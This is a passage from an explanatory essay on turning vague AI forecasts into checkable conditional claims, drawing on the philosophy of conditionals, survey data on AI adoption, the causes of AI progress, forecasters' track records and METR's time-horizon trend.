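Lewis's own proof is almost as short. Assume that A could be true with B or without it, and start from the law of total probability:

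P(A→B) = P(A→B | B)·P(B) + P(A→B | not B)·P(not B).

Someone who learns that B is true has new probabilities, and Adams's thesis must hold for those too. The conditional then has the probability P(B | A and B), which is 1. For someone who learns that B is false, it has the probability P(B | A and not B), which is 0. Putting these into the first line gives

P(A→B) = 1·P(B) + 0·P(not B) = P(B).

But we assumed that the probability of A→B is P(B|A), so P(B|A) = P(B), and no condition ever changes the probability of anything. In the 100 futures of the first section, this would mean that 0.5 equals 0.34. Philosophers call the proof a *triviality result* because the assumption can hold only in trivial cases.

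The proof assumes that A→B is the same statement before and after someone learns about B. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, ruled out several other ways of avoiding the result, for example by showing that it holds even if people never become completely certain of their evidence. But he conceded that his arguments don't rule out the view that "if A, B" expresses different statements for people with different beliefs. That view is awkward for forecasting, because if one forecaster affirms "if AI keeps improving, it will become pervasive" and another with different evidence denies it, they might be talking about different statements and not disagree at all.

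Philosophers drew different conclusions from the result. Lewis kept Adams's thesis as an account of when people are willing to assert a conditional, but held that the conditional is false only when A is true and B is false. To explain the gap between assertion and truth, he adopted Jackson's (1979) proposal that a speaker who says "if A, B" also signals that their belief in "not A or B" would survive learning A. The sceptic's confidence would drop from 92 to 20 percent on the news that AI is still improving, so the sceptic shouldn't assert the conditional. But the account still implies that the conditional is probably true, which the sceptic would deny.

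Adams and Edgington concluded instead that the speaker of a conditional asserts B under the supposition that A, and that P(B|A) measures confidence in B under that supposition. On this view, the conditional is not a statement about the world that can be true or false. Ciardelli and Ommundsen, in *Probabilities of conditionals*, defend an updated version of this view and warn that the ordinary law of total probability fails when applied to the conditional itself. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die, and consider "if the number was below four, it was a two". Its probability is 1/3. If we learn that the number was even, the probability rises to 1, and if we learn that it was odd, it falls to 0. Even and odd are equally likely, so averaging gives 1/2 instead of 1/3. To get 1/3, we have to weight "even" by its probability among the numbers below four, which is 1/3.

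Others give the conditional a truth value only when its condition holds. Cantwell (2006), in *Indicative conditionals*, and Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2024), in *Probability for Trivalent Conditionals*, count it as true if A and B both happen, false if A happens without B, and neither if A fails. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger compare the last case to a bet that is called off, an idea that goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They define the probability of a conditional as its chance of being true divided by its chance of being either true or false. In the 100 futures, "if AI keeps improving, it will become pervasive" is true in 30, false in 30 and neither in 40, so its probability is 30/60, or 0.5. Adams's thesis follows from the definition. Under this definition, however, some familiar laws of probability fail for complex sentences that contain conditionals.

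It matters little to someone reading a forecast whether a conditional is void when its condition fails or is a kind of statement that cannot be true at all. On either view, the speaker claims nothing about futures in which AI stalls, which makes the forecast harder to test.

### What did happen and what would have happened

Everything so far concerns *indicative* conditionals, whose condition may still turn out to be true. *Counterfactual* conditionals are usually about a condition that the speaker takes to be false. Philosophers illustrate the difference with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

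- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the indicative, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. To accept the counterfactual, you would have to believe in something like a second assassin waiting in case Oswald failed. Both sentences suppose that Oswald didn't do it, but in the indicative we keep our knowledge that Kennedy was murdered, and in the counterfactual we give it up. (The pair is usually credited to Adams, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, his own sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today.)

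The same contrast arises with AI. Suppose an office doubled its output in the year it bought AI tools. "If AI didn't double the output, something else did" is safe, since we know the output doubled. "If AI hadn't doubled the output, something else would have" means the office didn't need AI to double its output, and that claim needs much more evidence.

On a well-known account by Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible world that is most like ours among those where its condition is met. Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this account. Suppose someone draws a 10-centimetre straw from a hundred straws, of which ninety are 10 centimetres long, one is 11 and nine are 20. The account appears to imply that if the straw had been longer than 10 centimetres, it would have been shorter than 15, because the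 most similar case is the 11-centimetre straw. But only one in ten of the longer straws is that short. Someone who asks what would have happened if AI had improved more could make the same mistake by imagining only the smallest possible improvement.

If AI progress stalls, a forecaster who said "if AI keeps improving, it will become pervasive" may be tempted to say instead "if AI had kept improving, it would have become pervasive". This kind of switch is sometimes fair. Edgington imagines warning someone that they will get hurt if they enter a building. They stay outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker can rightly say that they would have got hurt, because the collapse is evidence for that counterfactual claim. A stall in AI progress is not evidence that AI would have become pervasive, so the forecaster would need other support, such as how quickly firms had adopted each earlier improvement.

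### Chaining and adding conditions

On the material reading, two conditionals always combine into a third: if A then B, and if B then C, so if A then C. This is unsafe when the conditionals are only probable. Consider the following argument:

- If governments ban AI at work, it had been improving fast.
- If AI improves fast, it becomes pervasive at work.
- So if governments ban AI at work, it becomes pervasive there.

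Both premises can be very plausible. Imagine 100 new futures. AI improves fast in 60 of them and becomes pervasive at work in 54 of those 60. Governments ban it in 4 of the 60, before it has spread, and in none of the other 40. The first premise then has a probability of 1 and the second has a probability of 54/60, or 0.9, but the conclusion has a probability of 0. Read as a material conditional, the conclusion has a probability of 0.96 because a ban is unlikely, so someone who relied on that reading would never notice the error.

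In Adams's original example, if Brown wins the election, Smith will retire to private life, and if Smith dies before the election, Brown will win. It does not follow that Smith will retire if he dies first. In both arguments, the middle step is about the usual cases, but the starting condition picks out an unusual one.

Conditionals can be chained safely by including the earlier condition in the next premise. The premises are then "if A, B" and "if A and B, C", and P(C|A) is at least P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). In the ban argument, the middle premise would have to be "if AI improves fast and governments ban it at work, it becomes pervasive there", which nobody would accept. Long arguments about AI often move from better models to automated research, then to rapid growth. Readers should check that the probability at each step is conditional on everything supposed earlier.

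Adding a condition can fail just as badly. In these futures, "if AI improves fast, it becomes pervasive at work" has a probability of 0.9. Adding "and governments ban it" to the condition lowers the probability to 0, while adding "and governments do not ban it" instead raises it to 54/56, or about 0.96. So a conditional forecast does not cover every way its condition might come true, and a reader who learns that a ban has passed can no longer use the 0.9.

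A forecaster can also get 0.9 by averaging the forecasts for a ban (0) and for no ban (0.96), with the ban weighted by its probability given fast improvement, 4/60. Using the overall probability of a ban, 4/100, would instead give about 0.93. Ciardelli and Ommundsen identify this mistake in the case of the die. The error is small here, but it grows if rapid progress makes a ban much more likely.

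### What "may" leaves open

The linguist Angelika Kratzer argues that an "if" clause narrows the possibilities that a word like "must", "might" or "probably" is about. On her account, someone who says "if AI keeps improving, it may become pervasive" considers only the possibilities where AI keeps improving, and says that it becomes pervasive in at least one of them. In the first section's example, AI keeps improving in 60 futures, and the speaker commits to very different claims about those futures depending on which word they use.

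| "If AI keeps improving, it..." | AI becomes pervasive in | Probability of B given A |
|---|---|---|
| "may become pervasive" | at least 1 of the 60 | above 0 |
| "may not become pervasive" | at most 59 | below 1 |
| "will probably become pervasive" | more than 30 | above 0.5 |
| "must become pervasive" | all 60 | 1 |

The actual number in that example was 30, so "may" and "may not" are both correct and "probably" just misses. A speaker can say both "if A, B may happen" and "if A, B may not happen" without contradiction. By contrast, the more confident a speaker is in "if A, B will happen", the less confident they can consistently be in "if A, B will not happen".

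Plain "will" is harder to interpret. Kratzer suggests that a conditional without a word like "may" or "must" contains an unspoken "must". But as Edgington points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if you buy the lottery ticket, you will lose" is very probably right but not certain. It seems better to read a "will" forecast as a claim that P(B|A) is high, and to ask the speaker how high.

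A "may" claim contradicts the view that the consequence is impossible, for example because some permanent physical limit would keep AI too expensive for most people to use. But few people hold such a view about AI becoming pervasive, so the claim rules out almost nothing that anyone believes. Many listeners will still take it to mean even odds, as the CIA's table showed.

Stating a probability removes this vagueness, and de Finetti's called-off bet gives the number a practical meaning. A speaker who puts P(B|A) at 0.8 should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if AI keeps improving and becomes pervasive, pays nothing if it keeps improving but does not become pervasive, and refunds the price if it stops improving. Another speaker might pay at most $30. If AI then keeps improving without becoming pervasive, the first speaker had given that outcome a 20 percent chance and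 the second had given it 70 percent. The result favours the second speaker by 3.5 to 1, though it doesn't prove either speaker wrong. If both had said only "may", the same result would have given no reason to trust one more than the other.

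## Restating the claim so that it can turn out wrong

A speaker who replaces "may" with "a 50 percent chance" still hasn't made a forecast that anyone can check. Two people could live through the same ten years, agree on every fact, and disagree about whether AI had become pervasive. To prevent that, the speaker needs *resolution criteria*, a written rule that says which observation, by which date, makes the forecast right or wrong. The whole restatement takes five steps:

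1. Choose a measure for the condition.
2. Choose a measure for the consequence.
3. Set a date for each.
4. Name who decides, and who takes over if they can't.
5. Replace "may" with a probability.

The probability comes last because the other four steps determine what it is a probability of.

### What counts as continued improvement

"AI keeps improving" is a weak condition, since one slightly better model would satisfy it. Karger and colleagues gave the economists they surveyed three scenarios for what AI might do by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours in 2025. AI keeps improving in all three, so someone who means only the rapid scenario has to say so.

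A numerical forecast is easier to check than a descriptive one, because somebody has to judge whether the world matches a description. METR, for example, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it more than half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 was two hours and 17 minutes. But Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A benchmark chosen today for a 2030 forecast could so become uninformative about the best systems by 2028. For this reason, the example below uses the description of rapid progress, with a panel of experts to judge it.

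### What counts as pervasive

One candidate is the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming put it at between 1 and 5 percent in 2024. Their survey asks workers how often they use generative AI and for how long on the days they do. People answer in ranges such as "1 to 4 hours", so the survey gives only a lower and an upper bound. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the midpoint in FRED, its public database, as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains.

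Karger and colleagues started from bounds of 1.3 and 5.4 percent for late 2024, which have a midpoint of 3.35 percent. The economists' median forecasts were:

| AI progress by the end of 2030 | Share of work hours, 2030 | Share of work hours, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Slow | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Moderate | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid | 24.2% | 62.0% |

Whether AI becomes pervasive on these forecasts depends mostly on the share of work hours that counts as pervasive. If the threshold is a tenth, the median economist expects AI to reach it by 2030 without any condition. If the threshold is half, the median economist expects AI to reach it by 2050 only after rapid progress. The superforecasters don't expect AI to reach half by 2050 even after rapid progress, since their median for that case is 33 percent.

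The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the newest measured value, 6.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The same series stood at 4.1 percent in late 2024, so the share has risen by about half. Comparing 6.3 with the economists' starting point of 3.35 would wrongly suggest that it had nearly doubled. If the share keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 11 or 12 percent by the beginning of 2030, a little above the economists' unconditional median. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 16 to 18 percent by then, between their medians for moderate and rapid progress.

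By other measures, AI is already pervasive. More than a billion people use it, so a speaker who had set the threshold at a billion users would already be right. Surveys offer several other possible measures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks people who report any use of generative AI, at work or at home. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes a Gallup poll that counts employees who use AI in their jobs, even if only occasionally. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a Census Bureau survey of firms with surveys of workers and executives.

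| Measure | Latest value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% (May 2026) | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| US employees who use AI in their jobs at all | 50% (February 2026) | Tom's Hardware |
| US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) | FRED Blog |
| US firms that have adopted AI | about 18% (end of 2025) | Allen |
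| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | FRED Blog |
| US work hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) | FRED Blog |

The values range from 62 percent to 2.2 percent for roughly the same year. Much of the difference is between using AI at all and using it a lot. Only a quarter of the users in the first row use it every day, or about 15 percent of everyone surveyed. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds the same pattern across occupations and calls adoption widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent.

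The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. The number of users is better for forecasting how many people will confide in chatbots. Work hours are better for forecasting productivity, but they have a weakness that could become serious. The survey counts the hours of people who work with AI, so if a company hands a whole job to AI and lays off the person who did it, those hours disappear from the survey. The share could then level off or fall while AI takes over more of the work.

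### Dates, a judge and a number

Karger and colleagues' scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, but their work-hours question is about the beginning of 2030. Read literally, the consequence comes almost a year before the condition. The forecasts still make sense, because AI on its way to the rapid scenario would already be very capable by early 2030. But a restated claim should date the condition before the consequence and leave firms some time to respond, so the example will use work hours in early 2032.

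A future round of the same survey can settle whether the consequence occurred, as in the economists' question. Under that question's rules, if the survey is discontinued, the Forecasting Research Institute will appoint experts to pick another study. Their choice could decide the outcome, because surveys don't always agree even on the direction of change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey found a fall in the use of generative AI for work, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues found continued increases. The criteria should also specify what happens if a survey changes its method, as the Census Bureau's did in late 2025.

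Even careful question writers make mistakes. In their question on wealth inequality, Karger and colleagues asked about the richest 10 percent of individuals, but the details below the question were about households. They admit the mistake in a footnote.

The last step is to add a probability. The economists' 24.2 percent is a median, so it implies roughly even odds that the share will be above 24.2 percent in early 2030 if progress is rapid. The odds are only roughly even because the figure is the middle of many economists' medians, and no single economist necessarily holds that view. A straight line between their 2030 and 2050 medians for rapid progress reaches about 28 percent in early 2032, so someone who agrees with them should put the odds of the share exceeding 25 percent by then at somewhat better than even. The economists were asked only for medians on this question, so their answers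 are little help in setting odds for other thresholds, such as 15 or 50 percent.

"If AI keeps improving, then it may become pervasive" now reads:

> If a panel of AI, economics and policy experts, voting at the end of 2030, most often picks the rapid scenario as the best match for what AI can do, there is a 60 percent chance that Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey will show Americans using generative AI in at least 25 percent of their work hours in the first quarter of 2032.

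This sentence is much clumsier than the original. But if the panel picks the rapid scenario and the survey then shows 12 percent, the result counts against the speaker, who can't defend the claim by arguing that 12 percent is "pervasive" in some sense.

### Conditions that contain their consequence

A claim can go through all five steps and still be true by definition if its condition already includes its consequence. For example, some definitions of "transformative AI" include the economic effects that the claim is meant to predict. The uncertainty about those effects is then part of the condition, where a reader may overlook it.

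Ambiguity about what "transformative AI" means causes the most error when people combine probabilities that rest on different definitions. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all jobs by 2050, and a 10 percent chance that economic growth will rise tenfold if it can. Let A be the arrival of transformative AI and B be the tenfold rise in growth. If "transformative AI" means the ability to do nearly all jobs, then P(A) = 0.5 and P(B|A) = 0.1. If it means the rise in growth, then P(A) = 0.05 and P(B|A) = 1. Under either definition P(B) is 5 percent, assuming that nothing else could cause the rise. But someone who takes P(A) from the first definition and P(B|A) from the second will get 50 percent, which is ten times too high.

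One can check for this fault by trying to describe a world in which the condition holds and the consequence doesn't. This is easy for the restated claim, since AI could outperform every freelance programmer while regulators and cautious managers keep it out of most offices. The fault is harder to spot when only a small part of the condition describes a consequence. For example, the slow scenario mentions that writers "enjoy a small productivity boost", which is an effect of AI rather than something it can do. All three scenarios also count an ability only if using it costs no more than paying a human professional. That rule is sensible, but it rules out one of the main reasons firms might not adopt AI, so forecasts of adoption under these scenarios should be higher than forecasts for equally able but expensive AI.

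### Capability and adoption

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using it. Without this warning, readers may take a rise in benchmark scores as evidence that AI is spreading, or low use in offices as evidence that AI has stopped improving.

Experts also confuse capability with adoption. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless say that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. The main difference between the questions was that one asked about tasks and the other about occupations, so the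 69-year gap does not estimate how long firms would take to adopt such machines.

### Abilities that can come apart

Each of the economists' scenarios covers research, problem-solving, creativity, the ability to act independently, and robotics. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-winning novel and run a publishing company, and robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI can do all the office work in this description, but robots are still slow and clumsy. Some panelists might call that rapid progress and others moderate, and the forecast would depend on how they weigh office work against robotics.

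This problem especially affects the work-hours forecast because it depends mainly on what AI can do at a desk. If the panel rates progress as "moderate" because robots lag behind, a world with superb office AI would be compared with the economists' moderate-progress forecast of 12.9 percent. A high figure would then make that forecast look too low, even though the error was in how the panel classified the world.

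Researchers bundle abilities because five abilities at three levels each give 243 combinations, too many to forecast separately. But a claim about one consequence needs to include only the abilities that affect it. If the claim is about work hours, its condition could leave out robots and cover only software, research and clerical work.

### Thresholds that move

A forecaster who predicted that AI would become "pervasive" may have defined that as having a billion users. Now that AI has that many, the forecaster may say the word meant being used for a large share of working time. This can be an honest correction, because people often learn that a threshold was poor only when the world reaches it and little seems to have changed. But the original forecast came true, and the forecaster should say so before making a new one with its own date and probability.

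A speaker can also lower the threshold afterward. If the survey shows that people use AI in only 12 percent of work hours in 2032, a speaker who predicted 25 percent could cite Gallup's figure instead. That figure reached half of all employees in 2026 because it includes people who use AI only occasionally. Writing down the measure in advance prevents both moves.

### A dispute over one question

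The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of several hundred specialists. In June 2025 it asked them about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios similar to the economists'. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. The institute's report first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

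Readers objected in November 2025 that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win the election. Similarly, someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would answer 23 percent for that scenario while giving it no chance of happening.

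Now take a forecaster who sees a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. This forecaster expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if that happens and 15 percent to choose it otherwise. The expected share is

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.215.

The forecaster might answer 21.5 percent, the average share, or 15 percent, the most likely share. A reader of the original report would have wanted to know the 10 percent chance, which neither answer gives.

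Readers also pointed out that the report had left out the words "best match". A panelist who thinks AI will barely improve still has to pick the slow scenario as the closest of the three, so choosing it doesn't mean expecting everything in it. People disagreed widely about how demanding that scenario was. Some thought AI had already reached it in 2025, while one critic put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

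By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question because in 2030 they can count votes and reward accurate forecasters, whereas nobody can settle objectively whether progress "was rapid". They also noted that the report's main findings didn't depend on this question, which was one of 18. Both points are fair, but the correction doesn't change how experts understood the question when they answered it. At least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread it, and others probably did too, so the 23 percent probably averages answers to different questions. The institute could have also asked for each expert's own probability of the rapid scenario, and scored only the forecast of the vote.

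In a survey sent out in October 2025, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The forecaster in the example would answer 10 percent, because "rapid" wins the vote only if progress really is rapid. This is still a forecast of a vote, so someone who distrusts the panel should give a different number for the progress itself. The economists' average for the rapid scenario was 14 percent, well below LEAP's 23 percent. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the wording, because the two surveys asked different people and the economists saw LEAP's early results before they answered.

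## Judging whether AI will keep improving

A panel can vote in 2030 on whether the restated claim's condition has been met, but the speaker hasn't yet said how likely the condition is. That depends on how much improvement the speaker means. Someone can be nearly certain that the best model of 2031 will beat the best model of 2026, but the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent. Both versions of "AI keeps improving" are forecasts and need evidence.

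### Prediction, prophecy and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished conditional predictions, "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies that Y will take place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that natural scientists mostly make conditional predictions. They can turn one into a prophecy only by adding the claim that the condition holds.

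Astronomers predict an eclipse by combining the laws of motion, which give the Moon's later position for any starting position, with an observed starting position. Popper thought long-range prophecies of this sort work only for isolated, stable and repetitive systems like the solar system, and not for human society. He was arguing against historicists such as Marx, who believed that history moves by its own laws towards a fixed end.

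In the first section's notation, P(A) and P(B|A) are both practically 1 for the astronomer, so P(B) is too, but nobody who forecasts AI is in that position.

Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law is universal, like the law that copper expands when heated. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, and it can slow or reverse when the conditions behind it change. "AI has improved quickly since 2019" describes a trend, so a forecaster who projects it forward has to say what caused it and give reasons to think the causes will last.

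Popper's most radical argument was that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This applies directly to AI progress, which depends on discoveries. But a forecaster can still estimate how often AI researchers will find something useful without knowing what they will find, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Popper granted that trends can be useful in practice, but claimed that no prediction can rest on one. That claim is reasonable if a prediction has to be certain, but too strong if it only has to come with a probability.

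### What keeps AI improving

AI progress depends on at least five things: computing power, algorithms, data, money and permission. Popper warned that people who pick out the "relevant" causes of a future event will probably pick the wrong ones. For example, a forecaster who had listed only bigger models and more text would have missed the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90 percent faster in April of that year. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success.

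Computing power could stop growing if companies ran short of chips, electricity or places to build. AI would probably keep improving even if training runs stopped growing for a while. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

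Algorithmic progress could stop if good ideas became too hard to find. Evidence from late 2026 suggests the opposite, though it is hard to interpret. Companies first train a model to predict text, and *pretraining loss* measures how badly it does so. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

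But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of what the models can do have not sped up to match. It also gives Kaplan's examples of the reverse, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index because reinforcement learning had improved them. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have concluded that Claude was not improving in that period, and might conclude today that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster than before.

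Part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of one year's published methods and one year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the result may not hold for the largest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, Patel and Han's figure for methods is probably too low for frontier models.

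Companies could run out of useful data, either good text written by people or tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes what happened when METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could therefore keep improving quickly at checkable work but slowly at work that needs judgement, so anyone restating the condition "if AI keeps improving" should decide which kind of work it refers to.

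Among the causes of AI progress, funding shows the most visible strain. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the large technology companies that run data centres to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. It puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and warns that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

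The Bank was assessing risks to the financial system, and it gave no probability that funding for AI will run out. A crash would also take time to affect the models, since companies would keep the chips and buildings they had already paid for. A crash therefore threatens a forecast for 2031 more than one for 2027. Investors lend partly because they expect AI to keep improving. If a few disappointing models led them to lend less, progress could slow further.

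Permission means that governments and AI companies allow development to continue. In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

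Amodei rejects halting AI development entirely as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also expects progress under his plan for a slowdown to "still seem fast". If governments adopted the plan, the condition "AI keeps improving" would still be met, but a condition that AI reach a specific level of ability by a specific date might not be. People would choose such a slowdown, unlike one caused by a shortage of chips or ideas, so a forecaster has to predict it from politics rather than from a technical trend.

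The five causes are linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities of lasting would understate the chance that they all last. With less money, companies would buy fewer chips, and with fewer chips they would benefit less from the methods that Davidson describes. Suppose that each cause has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. The chance that all five last for five years is 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent, if they fail independently, and 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, if they always fail together. The true chance is somewhere between these two figures.

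Even 77 percent could be too low for the weaker versions of the condition, since progress can continue after one of its causes fails. Better algorithms can partly make up for scarce chips, as they seem to have done at Anthropic. AI may also be becoming a cause of its own progress. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

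### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks predicted, among other things, how AI would score on several benchmarks. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
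| Second benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Third benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters gave all three results less than a 50% chance, but the superforecasters, who had the better general forecasting record, were further off. The experts gave the results 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. The evidence is weaker than that, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all three. It still suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars does not carry over fully to AI.

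A later forecast was wrong in the same direction. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's large panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

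Somebody who said 60 percent was right to think the event more likely than not, but the forecast also implied that it was unlikely to happen in the first year or so. If the chance was the same every year for 15 years, a total of 60 percent works out at about 6 percent a year, because 0.94¹⁵ is roughly 0.4. Most experts presumably expected AI to get better with time, which would make the chance in the first year or so lower still. Either way, the median expert would have been surprised by the timing.

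Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. The November results depend on the test setup:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
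| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

On the standard setup, the best score rose from 1 percent in March to 79 percent eight months later. Reporting a rise from 1 to 100 percent counts the change of setup as progress by the model.

Forecasters have also expected too much. The *AI 2027* forecasters found that progress in 2025 ran at about two thirds of the pace they had predicted. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress could have produced AI by August that completed eight-hour software tasks half the time, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours at that success rate. Then in November 2026 METR's estimate surprised the *AI 2027* team in the opposite direction. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lifland and colleagues call the most bullish of them,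 had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent.

Forecasters' record suggests leaving wide margins and giving fast progress more weight than superforecasters did in 2022, but it doesn't support adding a fixed amount to every forecast. Almost all these results come from tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning is strongest, so they are poor evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's progress at work that needs judgement.

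### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known trend in AI is METR's *time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mainly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

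METR updated its figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is roughly consistent with the increase from two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is just over four doublings in 15 months, although METR added longer tasks between those dates.

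If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The choice of doubling time, d, makes a very large difference. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table starts from 40 hours in late November 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon reaches a working year | Horizon after five years |
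|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | 10 weeks | July 2028 | about 2,100 working years |
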